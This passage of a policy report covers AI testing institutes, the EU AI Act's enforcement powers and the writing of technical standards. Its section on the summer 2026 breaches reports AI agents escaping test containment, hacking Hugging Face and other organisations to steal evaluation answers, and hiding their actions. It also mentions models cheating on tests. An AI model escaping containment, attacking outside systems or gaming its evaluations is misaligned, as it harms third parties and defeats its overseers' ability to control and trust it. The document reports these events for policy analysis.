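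Its main product since then is a first guide to good practice for the independent organisations that test models. Members completed the guide around a meeting in Seoul in 2026. It covers how to choose, run and score a test, and how to keep records. The network plans further guidance, especially on AI agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

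### Joint tests, and why scores differ

In its first year, the network ran three joint testing exercises in which several institutes worked on the same problem and compared methods. The first accompanied the San Francisco launch.

The second, in February 2025, looked at whether models that seem safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to Australia's Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States was the only member that did not take part. A developer that checks its safeguards mainly in English may not notice that they fail in Swahili. Testing for this is hard because results can differ between languages for reasons other than the model. A translated request may be milder or blunter than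 the original, and the person or model marking the answer may judge less reliably in one language than in another.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the participants were as interested in the method as in the scores, because small changes in a test's design can alter its result considerably. An agent takes many steps, so a difference in its tools or time limit can affect everything it does afterwards.

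Two institutes can also get different results by chance alone. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10% and two institutes each gave it ten attempts under identical conditions, each institute would have a 35% chance of seeing no successes, a 39% chance of seeing one and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. One institute could report that the model cannot carry out the attack while the other reported a success rate of 20%.

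The scoring rule can make a bigger difference. Some testers report the average success rate, while others count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once. For a model with success rate *p* on each of *n* independent attempts, the second measure is

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The 10% average is a fair guide to how reliable the model is as a tool, but the 65% figure is more relevant to misuse, because a criminal can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

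Testers also differ in how much effort they put into getting a model to perform at its best, which specialists call elicitation. Better prompts, more computing time or more suitable tools can raise a score, so a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers gave up early. Cheating, where a model finds a shortcut to the answer, can inflate a score. A tester who checks only the final answer will count the shortcut as a success, while one who reads the records of the run may mark it as a failure.

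The two institutes published different estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed leading models. CAISI put it about eight months behind the American frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it and another open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The estimates don't contradict each other, because the British institute compared only cyber skills, while CAISI tested a wider range. *US to evaluate upcoming models* explains that CAISI combined one test of its own with nine public tests, which also covered coding, mathematics, science and reasoning. A minister who saw only the two estimates might think that one institute had made a mistake.

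### A letter to the prime minister

According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, giving developers a chance to fix them. Published tests after which a company held back a model are harder to find. The clearest recent case of an institute affecting policy is a letter about AI development as a whole that UK AISI sent to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November (AI Security Institute, 2026).

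The letter reported that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. The institute thought AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, but stressed that this was highly uncertain. It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

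Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and had it published. He then proposed four principles, which appear in the transcript that Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published:

- People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and to intervene.
- Developers must tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
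- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies.
- AI should serve good purposes, with developers keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

He wants these to be the starting point for an agreement in the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Besides the letter, he cited talks with other leaders and with AI companies, including Anthropic, and a sharp rise in reported cyberattacks that used AI. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda, but the institute's warning gave him a technical basis for a stronger position. The warning carried weight because the institute had spent three years testing the models. The principles are not yet law, and the third would give outside experts more access than UK AISI can demand today.

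### Should expertise or legal power come first?

Critics of the voluntary system argue that an institute has little leverage if it cannot refuse approval. A company can decline to submit a model, submit it too late for serious testing, or release it despite a bad result. The institute may also hesitate to publicly criticize a company whose next model it hopes to test. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress could create and fund an independent American authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them.

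Supporters reply that governments need to know how to test a model before they can sensibly forbid one. When UK AISI opened, few officials anywhere had that knowledge. The institute has since attracted leading specialists despite paying less than private companies, and several other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI says it wants to develop good practice with industry that could later inform formal technical standards, and does not seek to impose requirements. Companies may also be more open with a partner than with an authority that can block their product, and so more willing, for example, to hand over a model without its safeguards.

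The Commerce Department's action against Fable 5 supports this reply by showing what can happen when officials use a strong power without a settled test. The differences between institutes' scores also support it, because a company that lost a licence over one score would soon find another tester that gave it a better score, and a court would have to decide which score to accept.

But the argument for waiting has weakened. The institutes now have years of experience and have completed dozens of evaluations, and the September dispute showed that even a cooperative company may withhold a model when its own government asks. New British legislation would not fully solve that problem, because the US government could still restrict what American companies send abroad.

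A law can give government testers access to models without giving them power to approve releases, though both sides tend to treat these as one power. Lawmakers could require companies to let government experts examine a model before release without anyone having to agree on a pass mark. The testers would keep their access even if a company changed its mind, and they could go on improving their methods in the meantime. The EU has partly done this by giving the European Commission legal power to demand access to general-purpose models.

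## The European Union's AI Office and its first enforcement test

The European Union has given its officials legal powers over advanced AI models that the British and American testing institutes lack. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from developers, examine their models, order changes and impose fines. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. By early December the office had sent both companies formal questions about the breaches but had not opened a formal investigation.

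### Duties for every model, and more for the largest

Lawmakers first meant the Act to cover only the uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. They added the underlying models after the launch of ChatGPT, as Bertuzzi recounts in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Every provider of a general-purpose model now has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) summarises:

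- It documents the model and gives the information to regulators when they ask.
- It tells companies that build products on the model what they need to know about it.
- It adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It publishes a summary of the content it used for training.

These duties apply to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, The Next Web reports. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission.

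"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's examples include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception.

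Article 55 of the Act sets the extra duties for providers of these models. They must test each model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion.

Like any rule based on training compute, the presumption can miss capable models. It covers the original GPT-4 but not the stronger Kimi K2 Thinking. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of parameters, training dataset size and number of registered users. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending the Commission an alert, which a simple majority of the panel must support, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

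### The code of practice

A duty to "assess and mitigate" risks does not specify how much a developer must do. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the EU's code of practice to address this, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties behind it and show in some other way that it complies.

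Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Bertuzzi reports that a year later Meta was still the notable exception among leading Western developers.

The code is much more specific than the Act. A signatory agrees, for example, to report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. It also commits to deciding who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four separate jobs the company must assign: overseeing how it handles risk, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring those who manage them, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The company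 must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

That explanation was needed more than a year after the experts finished the code, which suggests that even the code's detailed parts are open to dispute. Still, the code fixes one weakness of the Seoul commitments, under which nobody was appointed to check whether companies kept their promises. The AI Office can compare a signatory's conduct with its promises and demand the documents it needs to do so.

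### What the Commission can do to a company

Companies had to follow the rules for new general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise them for the first year. They have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission now has five powers, which vary in severity.

1. **Requesting information.** The Commission can ask for technical documents, test results and explanations. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.
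2. **Evaluating a model.** If the documents are not enough, or if officials suspect a systemic risk, they can test the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. They can demand access to the model, including its source code. They can also question staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026).
3. **Ordering measures.** The Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties. It can also require new safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk.
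4. **Restricting market access.** The Commission can make a provider limit the sale of a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
5. **Imposing a fine.** The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with turnover *T*, the largest possible fine is

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × *T* and €15 million

The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Below that threshold the maximum is €15 million, which is 5% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €300 million. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story in Dunya News, gives a maximum of 7%, but that is the Act's limit for banned practices, such as manipulative systems that cause serious harm.

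A company can be fined even if it has not released an unsafe model. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". These fines matter because regulators can rarely prove other violations if they cannot get information.

The EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. Agence Europe reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, had pointed out that companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, access to models from August.

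Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, and the Commission has to find a reason to intervene.

### The breaches of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had escaped from a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation, according to The Next Web.

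Anthropic disclosed a second case, in which one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts co-chaired by Bengio, assessed the breach of Hugging Face. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity basics. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better security for test environments would address the first problem, but an agent that looks for ways around that security is harder to plan for. Article 55 is relevant to both problems, since it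 requires cybersecurity as well as an assessment of systemic risks such as loss of control.

On 31 July, two days before its new powers began, the Commission said it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies had already told EU officials about the incidents.

### Two rounds of questions

The Commission made two rounds of formal requests, and only the second was specifically about the breaches, so some reports date the first requests to August and others to October.

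The first requests went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Two days later Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, but she did not name the companies. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

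Reuters reported instead that the Commission had asked the 30 or more companies about safety in late August and about copyright later. Mätzler said that the requests covered the general duties and that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions under Article 55, which fits Euractiv's version better. Virkkunen later said that Chinese companies had also received requests.

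The second round came in October. On the 9th, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. The same day, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control. The panel has since contributed questions to the requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, so at least some of the requests must have gone out after the special meeting. The Commission asked the two companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result.

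Part of the confusion comes from a speech in Dublin on 14 October, in which Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, the topics of the August round. Euronews reported the same day that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Readers could easily assume that both statements describe the same letters.

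On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced an investigation as of 6 December, when Stanciuc reported on the matter.

The Commission has moved quickly for a new regulator, sending questions about the breaches within about ten weeks of gaining its powers. But AI companies release new models every few months, so a year-long investigation may end with findings about models that few people still use.

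### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Both breaches happened during testing, so Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated them as a test of the law's reach.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escape as the company putting the agent into service.

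One of the Commission's two arguments is about effects. An anonymous official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Euronews reported that the breach of Hugging Face affected customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

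The problem with this argument is that the exemption depends on what stage a model has reached, not on where an accident causes damage. The Act does withhold the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", but it defines this as a trial deliberately run outside the laboratory, and an escape does not fit that definition well.

The other argument is about what the companies should have done before the escape. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 offers some support, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if the duty began only on the day of release. Virkkunen has also said that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle. The code of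 practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, does too, and it expressly includes development before release.

A defence lawyer could reply that the exemption limits the scope of the whole Act, including Article 55. On this reading, "development" means choices during training that cause harm after release, or further work on a model already on sale. The lawyer could add that a voluntary code cannot extend a law.

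The argument from risk assessment still looks like the stronger of the Commission's two. It rests on the wording of a specific duty, and officials can judge from documents whether a company took reasonable precautions. It would be stronger still if one of the models was already on the EU market, since the exemption would then no longer cover that model. Euronews reported that the two known incidents happened before the models were on that market, but the October requests covered all escapes and may turn up others. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, though a company may do that as a precaution without accepting that the Act applies.

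If the exemption covers escapes from testing, the Commission can act on a dangerous model only after its release, even though the models in these two cases did their damage before release. Other laws, such as those against hacking, would still apply, but they cover the break-in, not how a developer manages its risks.

A broad reading that treated every escape as an offence might also lead companies to test less or disclose less. Developers have to test for dangerous abilities to find them, and the British institute's own agents acted against real people during one of its evaluations. A rule that punished poor precautions rather than the accident itself would reduce that danger. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's courts will probably settle the matter, because a company can ask them to cancel it.

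### Too few staff, too much paperwork

The AI Office had 140 staff earlier in 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The office oversees some of the world's richest companies, which compete with it for specialists. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has spoken of the office's "lack of capacities" and wants it to focus on priorities it shares with the officials who regulate online platforms.

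The Commission replies that it can draw on outside expertise. The scientific panel's 60 members began renewable two-year terms in June 2026. Most are academics, according to the Commission. The Commission is also turning to specialist AI safety firms and gets support from the EU's cybersecurity agency. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has become the office's lead scientific adviser. The office has opened confidential channels for complaints and for whistleblowers inside AI companies, who may know about problems that no outside test would find.

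This help has limits. Panel members serve alongside their other jobs, and in late November the panel was still deciding what its first work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control should cover. The AI Office was also looking for experts to advise it on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. The Office has the power to evaluate models but is still working out how best to use that power. Officials also have to run any investigation themselves and defend the result in court, even if outside experts advise them.

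Because the AI Office has so few people, its choice of cases matters a great deal. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told Euronews that enforcement "should not be headline-driven". She wants the Commission to examine discrimination and other threats to rights as well as cyberattacks and loss of control. The October requests focused on cyberattacks and loss of control, though it would have been odd for a regulator to ignore two break-ins by the systems it oversees.

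Companies complain mainly about cost. They argue that the Act slows innovation and makes them spend money on lawyers that they could have spent on engineers. Bertuzzi writes that some advanced models may reach Europeans a few weeks later than other customers while developers finish their compliance work. Some companies also say the rules are already out of date.

Virkkunen disagrees that the rules are outdated, since the Act requires risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring without fixing a list of dangers in advance. Bertuzzi suggests a short delay might be worthwhile if people can trust the models that are released. The heaviest duties also apply to models that cost millions of dollars to train, so the companies that build them can usually afford a compliance team. The complaint is stronger for small developers, which still have to prepare the documentation, the copyright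 policy and the training summary.

### Do EU rules change what companies do elsewhere?

The EU has few leading developers of its own, so the Act will do little about the risks of frontier AI unless American and Chinese companies change their behaviour. They could do so through the "Brussels Effect", in which either companies follow EU rules everywhere because running two systems is expensive, or other governments copy the law.

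Companies are more likely to apply some EU rules worldwide than others. A developer can easily attach a label or a legal notice for European users alone, but it would be hard to protect a model's weights from theft only in Europe, or to train a separate, safer version of a very expensive model for one market. If the Commission required stronger containment during testing, a company would probably use it for all its tests, since a model that escapes can attack a computer in any country.

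Some evidence suggests that companies have already responded. The Future of Life Institute found that five leading developers, all American, published fuller safety frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. These frameworks describe how a company manages risk wherever it operates. The deadlines came close together, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the EU. Anthropic also shared Mythos two months before access became mandatory, which is consistent with the coming powers giving the Commission leverage, although the company may have had other reasons.

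The evidence of the Act's limits is at least as strong. According to Euractiv, many developers have published only a brief summary of their training data, or none, although the duty to publish has applied to new models since August 2025. If the Act has not yet secured full compliance inside the EU, it can hardly have done so elsewhere. Later European launches also show that companies can treat the EU as a separate market. The breaches happened at two companies that had signed the code's safety and security chapter about a year earlier.

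Most other governments have taken more of a wait-and-see approach to AI than the EU, according to Bertuzzi. The United States opposes the way the EU regulates American technology companies. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, fears that the US government will treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on American commercial interests. A tariff could cost European exporters far more than an AI company would pay in fines, so the Commission has a reason to be cautious even when its case is strong.

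A formal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic would give a clearer answer than anything so far. The Commission would have to say what precautions it expects from companies that test dangerous models. Both companies develop their models mainly in the United States.

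## How technical standards are written and given legal force

The AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to manage risks. It doesn't specify what level is appropriate or how to manage the risks. EU lawmakers left those details to technical standards, which private committees write and the European Commission then approves. The committees missed two deadlines, and in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems by a year or more, partly because the standards were not ready.

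### Why lawmakers leave out the detail

No single figure for accuracy would work in a law. If one scan in 100 shows a tumour, a program that always reports "no tumour" is 99% accurate but misses every tumour. A sensible rule would also limit how many tumours the program may miss, and hiring software would need different tests. A parliament can't write such tests for every product, or amend the law each time engineers find a better test.

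Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. The European Commission explained this in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, write most of these standards. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which experts join through their national body, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Internationally, ISO and IEC have a joint AI committee in which each participating country has one vote. In the United States, private organisations write most standards. NIST publishes voluntary guidance, such as its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, and sends experts to the international committees.

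### One standard, from request to legal force

EN 18286 was the first standard to gain legal force under the AI Act. It describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures and records a company uses to control how it designs, tests and maintains its AI. The standard went through five steps.

1. **Request.** In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems. It revised the request in June 2025 to fit the final Act.
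2. **Drafting.** A working group of JTC 21 wrote the text. Commission officials attend such meetings to explain the law, but they neither draft nor vote.
3. **Public enquiry.** CEN and CENELEC sent out the draft for comment on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. Anyone can comment through a national standards body.
4. **National votes.** The national bodies voted between 14 May and 11 June 2026, according to ISS's *dnaSRPS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the record of Serbia's standards body. Larger countries' votes count for more. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July.
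5. **Citation.** The Commission checked the standard against the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. It took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The fifth step creates a "presumption of conformity". A company that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that it meets the requirements. For some biometric systems, following the standards also lets a company assess its own product instead of paying an outside body.

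The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17 of the Act and deals with how a company organises its work, although CEN and CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything". It doesn't set the error rate at which hiring software becomes unacceptable. Companies are still waiting for the standards on risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

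No such standards exist for general-purpose models. The Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. Developers can sign the code of practice instead, but this does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### How late standards delayed the law

The Commission originally wanted the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, then by August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

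In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. A draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the final vote, leaving the committee to deal with any comments in the next version, though EN 18286 still went to a vote.

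Meanwhile the law's own deadlines were getting close. The EU moved them with an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

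Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. The final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), attributes the change both to the standards committees and to member states that were late in setting up enforcement authorities.

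The Commission had proposed that the rules apply once the standards and other guidance were ready, and by the new dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies may therefore have to comply without standards, but a slow committee can no longer delay the law.

The new timetable is still tight. EN 18286 gained legal force 349 days after its public enquiry began. At that pace, a draft that enters enquiry after 18 December 2026 will miss the December 2027 date, although skipping the vote would save some time. In October 2026 all the other requested standards were still in development. The Commission could write its own "common specifications" to replace missing or poor standards, but in February it said it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead.

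The delay will leave some systems exempt even after the rules start. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before then, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the rules, as long as the design doesn't change. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 therefore gets an exemption it would not have had under the original start date.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real, because the EU postponed its demands on high-risk systems, which she considers excessive, without relaxing them. The extra time does help with the missing standards. It will be easier to judge whether the demands are excessive once the standards specify what companies have to do.

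### Do companies control the committees?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies (54 members) or consultancies (24), while 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). Microsoft and IBM had four members each.

The Commission cites a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The survey and the campaigners' count could both be right if the survey classed consultants as independents, since companies alone made up only 38% of members in the campaigners' count. Industry's share of the committee would then depend largely on who the consultants' clients are. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the committee's membership list doesn't name employers and the Commission says it has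 no official figures.

Having a seat does not guarantee influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The European Trade Union Confederation chairs the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental group ECOS mostly just follows the work. The EU gives these four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for standards work in all fields, while a large technology company can easily pay several people to attend meetings for years.

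The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that writing a usable specification takes people who know how to build the systems, and that companies are its main users. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups, it would have to exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. Companies also have no vote of their own when the national bodies decide on a standard. The Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard, and Parliament or a member state can object to it afterwards.

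These are good reasons to let companies take part, but weaker reasons for secrecy. Corporate Europe Observatory also asked for the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings. The Commission replied that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the standards they publish. Naming an expert's employer seems less likely to harm those interests.

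The EU's top court has treated harmonised standards, which the Commission requests and cites, as part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose finished standards. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts. On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman closed her inquiry into the AI standards without finding maladministration. In the decision, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

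### Can a specification protect a right?

*Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Better representation would not answer this deeper objection. Product standards have traditionally dealt with physical safety, and the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including rights "might appear as a new challenge".

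Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have the required qualification. Software that selects exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors, but it selects men at a higher rate. To select both groups at the same rate, it would have to reject qualified men or accept unqualified women. A standard can explain how to measure error rates and selection rates. Whether the difference in selection rates is lawful depends on other facts, such as whether the job really needs that qualification, and a court may have to decide.

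The Commission's checklist for standards has the same problem. A standard should avoid interpreting the law, but it should also leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain reproducible tests. A committee can hardly set a pass mark for discrimination without interpreting discrimination law.

A standard can require a company to measure errors for each group, keep the results and explain its choices. This would give courts and regulators evidence they often lack today. The presumption of conformity applies only to the AI Act, so a rejected applicant can still sue under discrimination law. Galvagna's objection is therefore strong against a standard that treats a score as proof of fairness, but much weaker against one that makes companies record the evidence.

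### A certificate and a questionnaire

Companies can also use voluntary standards that don't depend on the European timetable. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. An outside auditor inspects these and can issue a certificate, which normally lasts three years with yearly checks. Anthropic, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business are among the companies certified.

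The other instrument comes from the Hiroshima process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October, the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the code, a questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security, incident handling and labelling AI-generated content.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Hiroshima reporting framework |
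|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages its AI work | What a developer says it does to follow the G7 code |
| Check | An outside auditor, whom the organisation pays | No outside audit |
| Result | A certificate | Answers that the OECD publishes |
| Users | Many kinds of organisation, with no complete public register | 20 organisations in the first round, in 2025 |

Neither an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor a Hiroshima report can show that a model is safe. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for approving releases and follows it, but the company may still approve a dangerous model under that procedure. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. A Hiroshima report may include more detail about how a developer tests its models, but readers have to trust the developer's account. Someone who wants to know whether a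 model can help with a cyberattack needs test results, and the government institutes are still working on common testing methods.

The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act, which would have saved CEN and CENELEC from writing EN 18286. It decided against this because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their aims and in what they mean by "risk". ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A product that is profitable but unfair to job applicants might pose little risk under ISO's definition but a serious risk under the Act's.

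### Why trade rules favour international standards

When the EU writes its own standard instead of using an international one, it also has to consider world trade law. Governments can use technical rules to keep out foreign goods, for example by requiring a test that only local firms can easily pass. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade therefore requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where they exist. A regulation that follows such a standard and serves a legitimate aim, such as safety, is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

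Peru used this rule against the EU in a dispute over sardines. An EU regulation allowed only one species, found mainly in European waters, to be sold as sardines, while an international food standard allowed other species to be sold under names such as "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the WTO's appeal body ruled that the EU should have based its regulation on the international standard.

A government may depart from an international standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve the government's aim. If another country challenged the European standard, the Commission would need a reason of this kind, such as its finding that ISO/IEC 42001 uses the wrong concept of risk.

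Common standards let a company design a product once for many markets and spare countries with few specialists from having to write their own. But those countries may then adopt rules from committees they could not afford to send anyone to. The WTO's members have agreed that international standards bodies should be open and transparent and should take account of developing countries' needs, but those who can pay to attend still have an advantage.

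The agreement covers goods, so how far it applies to AI is uncertain. It clearly covers a hospital scanner with built-in AI, but a chatbot that a foreign company offers over the internet may count as a service. The WTO's rules on services put much less pressure on governments to follow international standards.

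## Two treaties: the Council of Europe convention and the World AI Cooperation Organization

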